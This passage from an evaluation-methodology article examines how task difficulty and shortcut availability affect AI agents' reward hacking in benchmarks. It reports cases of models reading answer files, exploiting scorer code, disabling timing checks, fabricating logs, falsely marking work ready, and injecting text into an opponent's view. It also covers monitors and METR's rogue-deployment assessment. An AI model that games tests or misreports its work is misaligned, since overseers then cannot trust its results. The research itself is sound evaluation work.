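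However, steps are probably not independent, because a shortcut is a lasting feature of a particular task. Suppose that 10% of tasks contain a shortcut, and that an agent working on one of them has a 5% chance of finding it at each step. The average chance at the first step is still 0.5%, but the agent finds a shortcut in 6.4% of 20-step runs and 10% of 200-step runs, and 10% is the maximum. Run length therefore matters far more if most tasks have obscure shortcuts than if a few tasks have obvious ones.

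Harder tasks seem to need longer runs. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) studies the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It compares the shortest successful run on each task that agents solved at least once. The median length of these runs was 24,829 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model writes) for tasks with low pass rates and 12,388 for tasks with high pass rates. Failed runs can be much longer. On one task that no agent solved in 33 trials, the median failed attempt used 275,373 tokens. Since half the runs in a set matched at 50% success are failures, runs in that set may be longer than the successes suggest.

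Zhao and colleagues studied the effect of run length on a fixed task. They measured the gap between results on visible and hidden tests as agents kept revising the same program. More revision did not reliably close the gap, and the largest gaps often grew. This suggests that a longer run can widen the gap even when the environment stays the same, at least when the agent is working towards visible tests.

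### When harder tasks are better guarded

All of these mechanisms can fail or work in the opposite direction. A designer who has spent weeks on a difficult task may also write hidden tests for it, or pay someone to try to break it. In Thaman's workflows, the last two steps are the hardest to fake, because the harness recalculates the results on data the agent never sees. A newly written task may have no published solution, while an easier benchmark that has been public for years may have many. Some large projects divide neatly into parts that are easy to test. In SpecBench, program length only weakly predicted the gap between visible and hidden test results (R² = 0.21), and some small tasks involved difficult interactions.

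Easy tasks can also have shortcuts. Wang and colleagues found a web-browsing benchmark in which many tasks accept any response that contains the right word or number. An agent could pass those tasks by listing many likely answers, even when doing the task properly would be easy.

The direction of the link therefore depends on the suite, and the evaluator has to measure it there.

### What audits have found

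In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI published an audit of the centre's past evaluations. An AI tool searched the transcripts for cheating, and people checked every success it flagged. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, agents cheated successfully in 0.3% of runs by finding solutions online. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 0.1% for looking up solutions and 0.2% for gaming the tests. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents have to exploit a known software vulnerability, the figure was 4.8%. These are all lower bounds because the tool may have missed cases.

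The CVE-Bench cheating was concentrated in a few of its 15 tasks, where several models found the same ways to make the target server fail without using the intended vulnerability. CAISI found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench challenge, but none guessed right. Only o3 and GPT-5, which were among the newest and most capable models in the sample, managed to cheat on Cybench by finding solutions online. A strong model may therefore be able to use a shortcut that a weak one can't, even in the same environment.

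Wang and colleagues searched for flaws before any agent had exploited them. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list the flaws and build a working exploit from them. The exploit must use the benchmark's official entry point and only the information and actions available to a model during a test. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. However, an ordinary agent working on its task, rather than searching for flaws, might never notice most of them.

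Neither audit relates flaws to task difficulty. CAISI reports its rates by benchmark, and its logs came from tests run for other purposes, with different models and different numbers of attempts. Wang and colleagues classify flaws by type, severity and the number of tasks affected. They found that most flaws affect either one task or every task in a benchmark, and that the most damaging ones affect nearly all tasks, often because the agent and the scoring program share an environment. Such a flaw can't make the hard tasks in a suite more open to shortcuts than the easy ones, but it can distort a comparison between models tested on different suites.

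Flaws in single tasks could follow difficulty more closely. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for such flaws in 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks by telling agents to pass each task without solving it as intended. They confirmed exploits in 331 tasks, with shares ranging from 12.9% to 24.0% across benchmarks, but they did not sort the tasks by difficulty either. The count also depends heavily on the kind of flaw. In an 89-task version of Terminal-Bench that both teams examined, BenchJack could exploit nearly all the tasks through a flaw in the shared design, while Bercovich and colleagues list 14 as exploitable.

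The Terminal-Bench 3 study comes closest to linking flaws with difficulty. Of 639 scored tasks, 125 had never been solved honestly. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found no fault in 78 of these. The designer's own solution failed in 14, infrastructure problems caused most failures in eight, and four could be passed only through an exploit. The remaining 21 lacked enough evidence that a solution worked. More than a third of the tasks that looked hardest were therefore doubtful evidence of difficulty, but few had a confirmed shortcut.

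The same study gives agents' average pass rates on proposed tasks that reviewers rejected: 17% for ambiguous tasks, 18% for broken or erratic ones, 41% for those with exploitable scoring and 64% for those rejected as too easy. By these figures, exploitable tasks were in the middle for difficulty. But the study counted every pass as honest unless the agent had been told to cheat, so unprompted cheating may have made the exploitable tasks look easier than they were. An AI model also assigned only one main reason to each rejection, so the figures don't show which tasks were both ambiguous and exploitable.

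None of these audits compares the number of shortcuts with an independent measure of difficulty, such as how long the tasks take skilled humans. Direct evidence on how shortcut availability changes with difficulty is missing.

### Filling the gap for one suite

An evaluator can collect this evidence for their own suite with three kinds of run from the Terminal-Bench 3 record. Running the designer's reference solution tests whether the harness accepts at least one legitimate solution. If a run that submits nothing passes, the scoring is faulty. Telling an agent to pass by any available means tests for shortcuts. The evaluator should use the same agent and instructions for every task, because searching the hard tasks more thoroughly would make them look more open to shortcuts. The search can also miss shortcuts, so finding none doesn't prove that a task has none.

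The next step is to compare the share of open tasks at different human lengths, though small suites limit what this comparison can show. Suppose the search finds shortcuts in 3 of 20 short tasks and 9 of 20 long ones. A difference at least this large would arise about 8% of the time even if shortcuts had nothing to do with length. Whatever the reason for the difference, the two sets still give the two models unequal opportunities to cheat.

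A successful reference run may provide little information about solving the task without shortcuts. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) warns about reference solutions that state the answer, such as an encryption task's solution that already includes the key. It recommends running agents in batches of five and reading the failures to see whether the task was hard or unfair. If several agents give the same wrong answer, the instructions may be at fault.

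Evaluators also need to check permissions for each task. In their checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions, Wang and colleagues advise against giving a whole benchmark one permissive default. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that agents most often used the internet to install software. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and limits cyber tests to package installation and approved sites. It learned that other evaluators were already running SWE-bench Verified offline only from their transcripts, so anyone comparing their results with CAISI's would have been comparing different environments. CAISI also found that it had never instructed agents not to look up Cybench solutions. An evaluator should write down such rules before deciding which actions count as shortcuts.

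The table below has one row for each thing to record. The entries are invented and describe a short task and a long task, like those given earlier to the old and new models.

| Check | What to record | 15-minute bug fix | Eight-hour project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring code readable | Whether the agent can read or edit it | Neither | Can read it |
| Answer reachable | Any copy in files, version history or online | None found | Fixed in a later public release |
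| Permissions beyond need | Access that the honest route doesn't require | None | Whole internet, when one package site would do |
| Honest route confirmed | Who or what has completed the task honestly | Three people | Reference solution, once |
| Steps allowed | The limit, and the number agents typically use | 50; about 20 used | 1,000; about 200 used |
| Consequences of an unsafe action | The worst that the agent's access permits | A false score | Damage to outside systems |

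## Experiments that vary difficulty and shortcuts separately

An audit can count the shortcuts in a set of tasks, but it can't show whether agents cheat more on the harder tasks because they are struggling or because cheating is easier there. An experiment can begin to answer that by changing the difficulty while keeping the shortcuts fixed, or by changing the shortcuts while keeping the difficulty fixed. Two benchmarks from May 2026 do both. Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark uses data and programming workflows, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* uses puzzle games.

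### Harder versions of the same tasks

Each step in Thaman's workflows has a standard and a hard variant. The hard variant has two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and inputs designed to make careless solutions fail. The agent receives instructions and submits its work the same way in both variants, and Thaman reports that the available exploits are also the same. Successful honest runs took more work on the hard variants, with a median of 23 tool calls (commands and similar actions) compared with 12 on the standard ones.

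All 13 models cheated more often on the hard variants, and the average of their rates doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. These are seven of the models:

| Model | Standard variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

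If each rate were as likely to fall as to rise, all 13 would rise together about once in 8,000 experiments. The evidence for any single model is much weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise from 0% to 1.8% is not statistically significant on its own, so the results don't establish that this model starts to cheat on harder tasks. The 13 models also attempted the same tasks, so a flaw in the hard variants could have raised all their rates at once.

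The invented case, in which the safer model had the higher rate, has a real counterpart in the table. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 86.2% of the benchmark's tasks and GPT-4o on 79.5%, so an evaluator matching tasks to ability might give Sonnet the hard variants and GPT-4o the standard ones. Sonnet would then cheat in 1.8% of its runs and GPT-4o in 0.9%, even though Sonnet cheats less often on both the standard variants (0.0% against 0.9%) and the hard ones (1.8% against 4.1%).

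Rates this low are too uncertain to rank the two models firmly, but the same thing happens at higher rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheats a little more than half as often as o3-mini on each kind of variant, yet it would look worse (8.2% against 7.1%) if it were tested on the hard variants and o3-mini on the standard ones. In 75 pairs of models on the benchmark, one model cheats less often than the other on both kinds of variant. In 27 of those pairs, that model would have the higher rate if it got the hard variants and the other got the standard ones. If the exploits are the same in both variants, difficulty alone causes these reversals, and equalising the shortcuts would not prevent them.

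The smallest rates also call for caution because at least one seems too low for the sample size. Thaman describes ten instances of each task family per model, which comes to 60 scored steps if every instance includes all six. One exploit in 60 steps would be a rate of 1.7%, but the paper reports 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3 on data pipelines. Including the chained runs would not bring the rate that low, and Thaman doesn't explain the figure. The large differences between models are safer to rely on than the exact percentages.

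### What else the hard variants changed

The hard variants have extra data and tighter limits, but they also have more decoys and more hidden checks. The added decoys or checks could affect cheating without making the honest work longer.

The decoys cast doubt on the claim that the exploits stayed the same. In describing how to harden the environments, Thaman lists decoys alongside cached answers and leftover scoring files as information that agents should not be able to reach. If the hard variants add decoys of that sort, they also add files that an agent could improperly use. The decoys could instead be misleading data that the agent has to sort through, which would only make the honest route harder.

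With more hidden checks, the agent can test less of its own work. This also happens at the fifth step of the chained tasks, so the jump in cheating there can't be attributed to length alone. There is still some evidence that length matters. Thaman also built chains from much simpler exercises, such as validating dates or counting functions in a program, and cheating generally rose with length in those too. It reached only 2.3% at five steps, compared with 8.1% in the main workflows.

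Tighter time limits may make some hard variants impossible to solve honestly, as AISI's hacking challenge accidentally was. Every run stops after 15 minutes, and the paper doesn't give separate success rates for the hard variants.

Some of these changes may have discouraged cheating. For example, hidden checks make a faked result less likely to earn credit, and stricter format rules exclude some lazy submissions. But the benchmark counts exploit attempts even when they fail, so these obstacles would lower the rate only if agents stopped trying. Added difficulty is still the most natural explanation for why the rate rose in all 13 cases, but the doubling reflects the combined effect of all the changes.

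### Removing shortcuts from the same tasks

Thaman then hardened the environments with four measures, first one at a time and then together.

| Measure | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Vary file names or add a code to intermediate results in each run | 5.2% |
| Verify each step | 4.4% |
| Remove access to files the task doesn't require | 4.1% |
| Score outside the agent's environment, with strict formats and protected files | 3.8% |
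| All four | 0.8% |

Success rates hardly changed, falling from 83.2% to 82.8%, so by that measure the tasks were no harder to complete honestly. Taken separately, the four countermeasures cut the exploit rate by a total of 8.5 points, which is more than the original rate, so some of them must block the same exploits.

In one task, the agent had to find certain request numbers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 instead copied the numbers from an index file that belonged to the scoring system and finished in two calls. When Thaman removed the file, o3 solved the task honestly. o3 could do the work all along, and its disposition was presumably the same both times.

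The 6.5% baseline doesn't match either column of the earlier table, whose averages are 4.6% and 9.2%. A pool with about 42% of runs on hard variants would produce it, and so might a pool that included chained tasks, but Thaman doesn't say which runs it covers. Thaman tested the same tasks with and without the measures, so the comparison between 6.5% and 0.8% should still be fair. However, Thaman doesn't break down the hardened runs by difficulty. If difficulty leads to cheating mainly by making agents look for shortcuts, the gap between standard and hard variants should nearly disappear once the shortcuts are gone. The overall rate of 0.8% leaves little room for a large gap, but it isn't a direct test of this explanation.

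Another comparison keeps the tasks fixed and changes the model. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training. R1-Zero then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for successful answers, while V3's later training relied mostly on examples. V3 cheated in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%), although their success rates were similar, at 77.8% and 81.2%. The two training procedures also differ in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone caused the gap. But the gap is too large for a mismatch in difficulty to reverse, since V3 cheated in 3.9% of runs on hard variants, far below R1-Zero's rate on standard ones.

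### Separate controls in puzzle games

The games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* let researchers change difficulty more cleanly. An agent plays a text version of a familiar puzzle and can also look through a simulated set of files. The researchers planted the solution in one file and a bug in the game's source code. The software records any use of either.

Five models played three games at five levels of difficulty, ten times each. In Wordle, a game of finding a five-letter word, the number of guesses allowed fell from six to two. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, went from three disks to seven. A sliding-tile puzzle was scrambled with 5 to 50 random moves. For most models and games, the cheating rate rose with every step up in difficulty. Allowing fewer guesses makes Wordle harder without adding files or hidden tests,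 so this result supports the difficulty explanation better than the hard variants of the workflows do.

Even so, a shortcut can become more valuable while remaining just as easy to find. The planted bug in the Tower of Hanoi lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one. For n disks, the fewest moves needed are

honest play: 2ⁿ − 1

with the bug: at most 2n − 1

because the player can move every disk except the largest to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, and then bring the others back. With three disks the bug saves two moves (five instead of seven). With seven disks it saves at least 114 (13 instead of 127). An experimenter can hold a shortcut's availability fixed, but making the honest route harder will usually increase what the shortcut is worth.

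The second control changes how well the answer file is hidden. The researchers used Wordle with no bug available, and each of the five models played 30 times at each of six levels. At level 0, the instructions give the file's location. At level 1, the agent has to list the contents of its home folder to find the file among others. Higher levels bury the file deeper among more clutter, and at level 5 it is also encrypted, with the key in a different folder. Cheating fell as the file became harder to reach.

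Two of the models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, read the file in every game at level 0 and in none at any higher level. An evaluator would therefore measure either the worst possible rate of file reading or the best, depending on whether they tested these models only at level 0 or only at higher levels.

The drop from 100% to zero may have less to do with honesty than it seems. An agent told where a file is could easily take that as permission to open it, and the Wordle instructions don't forbid reading other files. At the higher levels, the two models may not have looked for the file. The software counts any reading of the answer as a hack, though the researchers acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity.

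### Finding a shortcut and using it

A low cheating rate can mean that an agent rarely finds the shortcut or that it finds the shortcut and doesn't use it. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately by planting clues that lead to a forbidden reference answer. An agent that notices a clue is counted as cheating only if it follows the clue to the answer. On the same examples, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than several newer models, and they also cheated less often after finding one. The newer models therefore cheated more for two reasons, which an overall cheating rate would have combined.

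Finding a shortcut can also take time. In another Wordle experiment, agents played ten games in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to find the answer file, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. A long run can therefore contain many violations that all follow from one discovery.

Agents may cheat before they have failed if the shortcut is easy to see. *Truthgate* (2026) examined coding tasks in which one test contradicts the instructions, so no honest solution can pass every test. Among 55 runs with cheating, the median cheat came at the model's fourth turn, and 16 agents cheated in their first version of the program, before running any tests. The length of a streak of failed tests predicted cheating no better than chance. This analysis was exploratory and covers only impossible tasks, but it weakens one simple explanation of why difficulty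 matters, which is that agents try honestly, fail repeatedly and then cheat. An agent that reads the test file at the start can already see that an honest solution won't pass every test.

### Different shortcuts, different rankings

The full benchmark in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* covers 12 models and adds two-player games with two more shortcuts: reading the opponent's private instructions and inserting text into what the opponent sees. For six of the models, the table shows the share of runs in which the model used each kind of shortcut.

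| Model | Answer file | Bug in the code | Reading the opponent's instructions | Inserting text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12% | 50% | 28.6% | 0% | 22.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |

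Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs less often than any of the other 11 models, but inserted text into its opponent's view more often than any of them. o3 did nearly the opposite. It would look far worse than Gemini if the suite had only single-player games, but would have a perfect record if all the games were two-player. The percentages are rough because each model had only about 25 runs in the games with bugs, so one run changes the rate by four points, though a gap between 0% and more than 30% is harder to explain by chance.

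In a capability-matched test, giving short and long tasks equal numbers of shortcuts does not make the comparison fair if the kinds of shortcut differ, for example if short tasks tend to leave an answer file where the agent can find it and long ones tend to expose the scoring code.

The harness can also change how models rank by cheating rate. Phan and colleagues ran six models on the same tasks, first in the software supplied by each model's developer and then in a general-purpose harness called Terminus-2. The cheating rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, averaged over nine task categories, rose from 41.6%, the lowest of the six, to 96.6%, the highest. GPT-6 Astra's average fell only slightly, from 51.7% to 49.2%. Switching harnesses can change several affordances at once, but the tasks were the same.

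### What agents expect a grader to notice

Experimenters can also vary oversight and grading while keeping the task and files the same. This gives some evidence about why an agent cheats, because an agent that is simply confused about the instructions should behave much the same whether or not anyone is watching.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) used 20 small programming tasks, each with a contradictory test, like those in *Truthgate*. No task could be completed honestly with a full score, so difficulty stayed the same throughout. They varied the pressure on the agent by telling it nothing special, criticising it for repeated failure or threatening it with shutdown. They also varied whether the instructions mentioned a human auditor who would review every change to a file. In their preregistered analysis, pressure raised cheating and mentioning the auditor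 lowered it, but neither effect remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

The exploratory results suggest that the averages were unclear because the models behaved so differently. Mentioning an auditor reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating from 97% of runs to 75%, and Kimi K3's from 57 runs out of 60 to 26. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus hardly reacted. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none of their 240. The kind of pressure also mattered. Among the three models in the registered study that cheated at all, criticism raised the rate from 68% to 86%, while the shutdown threat left it at 67%.

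The Wordle researchers also found that threatening agents with replacement had little effect, and that Claude and Gemini cheated less when the stakes were higher. Raising the stakes in the instructions is evidently a poor substitute for making a task harder.

Other experiments changed what DeepSeek V4 Pro believed about checks in the middle of a realistic job. The agent had to make a web dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked, and to mark the work as ready only if it succeeded. It could check both requirements itself, but the project's automatic test was not working. In one run, the model met the time limit by spoiling the charts' colours, observed that nothing would catch this, and marked the work as ready. Such behaviour occurred in only 2 of 77 runs.

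Researchers returned to a point just before that decision and had the model continue many times. When they inserted a notice that the automatic test was working again, the cheating stopped. A notice that the repair was still pending had at most a small effect, so being reminded of the test doesn't explain the change.

The same notice failed in a run where an overloaded computer had produced erratic timings. The model had concluded that its program would be fast enough on a normal machine, and fear of detection can't deter an agent that believes it isn't cheating. In continuations from shortly before the decision, the model marked the work as ready 73 times out of 96 without the notice and 55 times out of 57 with it. Both experiments started from selected moments in unusual runs, so they show what can drive cheating in this model but provide little evidence of how often it happens.

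Grading rules also had a strong effect. In a task with six tests, one of them wrong, DeepSeek V4 Pro was much more likely to write the expected answers into its program when one failure meant no credit than when it could still get five-sixths of the credit. The required program was the same in both cases. An evaluator who grades long projects as all or nothing and short exercises test by test could therefore find more cheating on the projects only because of the grading. In a version of the task where the model wrote expected answers into its program in 12.2% of runs, letting it ask the user a question reduced the figure to 0.4%.

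Oversight of one action can also lead to misconduct in another. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was asked to identify a secret number from unreliable hints. In 41 of 98 runs, it cheated by reading the answer from a file. When it was told that a grader would review its log of guesses, it cheated in 45 of 94 runs and fabricated log entries in 26 of those 45. Counting only forbidden file access would have shown almost no effect from announcing the review.

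Clearer instructions sometimes reduce cheating more than the threat of an audit does. Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the written specification takes priority over a contradictory test, and that the agent should leave the test failing and report the conflict. With this sentence, none of the seven models cheated in any of 280 runs. The original instructions had asked agents to follow the specification but also said that acceptance required passing every test, so the added sentence resolved a real conflict and gave them an honest way to finish. Prompts helped much less where there was no such conflict. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven agents, and instructions that drew attention to validity lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. In the puzzle games, explicitly forbidding hacks reduced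 cheating but did not eliminate it.

All these interventions are limited because a model may recognise an edited prompt or a sudden notice as part of a test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead give models opposing beliefs before the task to see whether the models seek reward.

### No common correction for all models

Difficulty and shortcut availability each affect how often agents cheat, but an evaluator can't subtract a standard allowance for either, because models respond differently. In Thaman's benchmark, moving to hard variants raised o3's cheating rate by 7.8 points, to 1.7 times its previous level, and DeepSeek-V3's by 3.3 points, to 6.5 times its previous level. An allowance based on one model would therefore be wrong for the other, whether it was measured in points or as a ratio. The differences were even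 clearer when a file was hidden. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 stopped cheating entirely at the first step, while the other three models responded more gradually.

Difficulty and shortcut availability may also interact. The difficulty experiment in the puzzle games left the shortcuts in place, and the hiding experiment didn't change the number of guesses. Neither shows how a model responds when the work gets harder and the shortcut gets easier to find at the same time, as may happen when an evaluator moves from 15-minute bug fixes to eight-hour projects.

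## Judging results where harder tasks also offered more shortcuts

Most published cheating rates come from tests that were not designed to separate difficulty from shortcut availability. When cheating is more common on the hard tasks in such a test than on the easier ones, there are several possible explanations. The result can still be informative if the reader works out what else differed between the tasks and which further runs would tell the explanations apart.

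The best-known case comes from METR's June 2025 report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. METR found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, the machine-learning research tasks mentioned earlier, it did so in roughly 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often.

The deployed version of o3 behaved similarly. In one task it had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The program it submitted searched the scoring process for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the step the scorer needed to time the program accurately.

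Both rates come from the same model, so a difference in disposition between models can't explain the gap. If an evaluator had given HCAST to a weak model and RE-Bench to a strong one, and both had behaved exactly as o3 did, the strong model would have looked worse, with a rate more than 43 times the weak model's.

An average over a small suite can also depend heavily on one task. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. In a suite of seven tasks with equal numbers of runs, one such task would produce an overall cheating rate of 14% even if the model never cheated on the other six.

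### Three explanations and how to test them

METR suggested three possible reasons for the gap: o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder, and the two suites used different scaffolding (the prompts and tools given to the model). The experiments on workflows and puzzle games show that visible shortcuts and difficulty can each raise cheating, but not how much either contributed to this gap.

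METR thought that seeing the scoring function might matter in two ways. It makes the function easier to bypass, and it may also give the model the idea of bypassing it. Comparing the original RE-Bench tasks with two altered versions could separate these effects. In the first altered version, the scorer runs on another machine and returns only a number, so the agent still gets feedback on its progress. The second is the same but adds a readable copy of the scoring code. If o3 tries to cheat about as often with the readable copy as in the original, and rarely without it, then reading the code is enough to prompt the attempts. If it rarely tries in either altered version, the ease of bypassing the scorer probably mattered more. The evaluator would have to count all attempts, including failed ones, because moving the scorer makes most of them fail.

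METR could begin to test the difficulty explanation without new runs by looking only at the HCAST tasks that take people about as long as the RE-Bench tasks. If o3 cheated in about 1% of those too, task length alone could not explain much of the gap. A stronger test would be to make the RE-Bench tasks easier while leaving the scoring code exposed, for example by starting the agent from a half-optimised program and telling it which changes remain.

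The scaffolding is the easiest difference to test. Running each suite with both scaffolds would give four combinations and show whether the cheating rate changes with the tasks or with the scaffold. However, swapping scaffolds would not test a possible fourth difference between the suites, the wording of the tasks. In its later evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR named the exact wording of instructions as another possible influence on cheating rates.

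Testing the explanations one at a time could miss a combined effect. To detect one, an evaluator could run the same tasks under every combination of visible or hidden code, harder or easier work, and one scaffold or the other. With 50 runs for each of the eight combinations, this requires 400 runs.

### How METR looked for cheating

The suites also differed in how METR searched for cheating. On RE-Bench, METR inspected unusually high scores by hand, then read every run in the three task families where it had found reward hacking. Reading every run revealed far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed. Scores on HCAST can't exceed 1, so they don't distinguish an honest success from a successful cheat. METR therefore had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, search the HCAST transcripts, and people reviewed the runs it flagged.

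If the automated monitor missed many cases, the 0.7% is too low and the gap is exaggerated. METR compared the monitor with a check of high scores, without the full reading, on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The monitor caught two of the three cases that the high-score check found, plus two that the check missed. If the monitor also caught two-thirds of the cheating on HCAST, the true rate there would be about 1.05%, and RE-Bench's rate would be about 29 times as high instead of 43.

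Three cases are too few to rule out a monitor that catches as little as 9% of cheating. At that detection rate, the HCAST rate would be about 7.4%, and the RE-Bench rate would still be four times as high. Differences in detection could therefore explain much of the ratio between the two rates, but probably not all of it. METR could settle the question with little work by running the monitor on the RE-Bench transcripts and having people read a random sample from HCAST.

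In one RE-Bench task, o3 often wrongly assumed that the answers to some programming problems were stored in its environment, and wrote code to read them. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking, though it acknowledged that the label was debatable. Hardening the environment would not prevent them, because there was no shortcut to remove.

### Long tasks in the Frontier Risk Report

A year later, METR published a much broader assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which cheating was one piece of evidence among many. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust.

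METR used cheating as evidence of whether agents might attempt harmful actions. According to METR's progress report, agents had cheated in a share of their apparently successful runs on tasks that take people hours. A share of apparent successes can be much higher than a share of all runs, and it can rise with difficulty even when the agent cheats no more often. If c is the share of all runs that pass by cheating and s is the share that pass honestly, then

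cheating share of apparent successes = c ÷ (c + s)

Suppose an agent passes 4% of its runs by cheating, on short and long tasks alike. On short tasks it passes another 76% honestly, so cheating accounts for 4 of every 80 successes, or 5%. On long tasks it passes another 16% honestly, so cheating accounts for 4 of every 20 successes, or 20%. The share is four times as high on long tasks because honest successes are rarer there.

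This measure helps in judging how far to trust a capability score, but it is a poor guide to how inclined an agent is to cheat, because it leaves out failed attempts. CAISI found in its own audit that failed attempts were much more common than successful ones.

The Frontier Risk Report is also a poor basis for ranking developers. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it let any of them withdraw without public notice. The report's incidents include cases that the companies found and reported privately, so a company that monitors its agents more closely could appear to have worse agents. These problems matter less for METR's question, which was what agents could do inside a company, because the permissions and shortcuts available there are part of the risk.

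### Very long tasks with few shortcuts

The same assessment drew on MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR developed with the research group Epoch AI. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest of the 25 programs would take an engineer weeks to months without AI assistance. One run on one of the largest tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days.

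Long tasks don't always have more shortcuts. MirrorCode's tasks are long, but Epoch AI designed the released version to block whole classes of cheating. The agent has no internet access. It can run the original program to see how it behaves, but the harness scores the agent's code in a separate sandbox without the original, so a submission that secretly calls it will fail. An average of 34% of the tests are hidden, so a submission can't pass by using a table of memorised outputs. Epoch AI also instructed agents to obtain high scores by cheating, and none succeeded with the current scaffold.

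A successful-cheating rate of zero on MirrorCode would therefore be weak evidence that a model is honest. The number of cheating attempts would be better evidence. An evaluator could compare attempts on MirrorCode's smaller and larger programs, which differ greatly in difficulty but have the same protections.

Cheating rates from an early version of the benchmark should be considered separately. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) announced preliminary results in April, after METR's assessment period had ended in mid-March. Epoch AI describes the current version's protections, so a reader can't assume that agents faced all of them during METR's assessment. A high rate of cheating attempts from that period would be evidence of how a model behaved on long tasks. METR would have to rerun the same model on the same programs with the current protections to tell whether the length of the tasks or an available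 shortcut caused the attempts.

Even in a sealed environment, agents may have an advantage because models have probably seen the original programs' code during training. Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed to rebuild some that did, so memorisation doesn't seem to dominate the results, although it may contribute. An agent that remembers part of a program breaks no rule, but its task is easier than the human completion time suggests.

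### GPT-5.6 Sol on a shared harness

In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. A change of harness, one of the explanations that complicated the o3 result, therefore can't explain why Sol ranks highest. METR published the ranking without the rates, so we don't know whether it detected cheating slightly more often in Sol than in the next model or many times more often.

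The models also faced broadly the same kind of work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes Sol's test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. But models tested before METR revised the suite in January would have faced a partly different set. The revised suite has fewer easily hacked tasks, which should lower later models' rates, and more long tasks, which could raise them. METR could check by comparing models only on tasks in both versions and searching the old transcripts again with its current methods.

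Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for Sol's rank than it was for o3's results on RE-Bench. On a shared suite, the tasks are easier for a stronger model, so it should have less need to cheat. Transformer puts Sol's horizon roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's when cheating counts as failure. If METR ran both on this harness, they had similar measured ability on similar tasks, and Sol still cheated more. Sol may also be more capable than this horizon suggests, because it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating. In that case the tasks were easier for Sol, and difficulty explains even less of its cheating.

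Ability could still affect METR's ranking in another way, because the ranking combines Sol's skill at finding shortcuts, such as the exploits in its interim submissions, with its willingness to use them. An evaluator could separate the two by telling each model about the same shortcut and the rule against using it, then seeing which models use it anyway.

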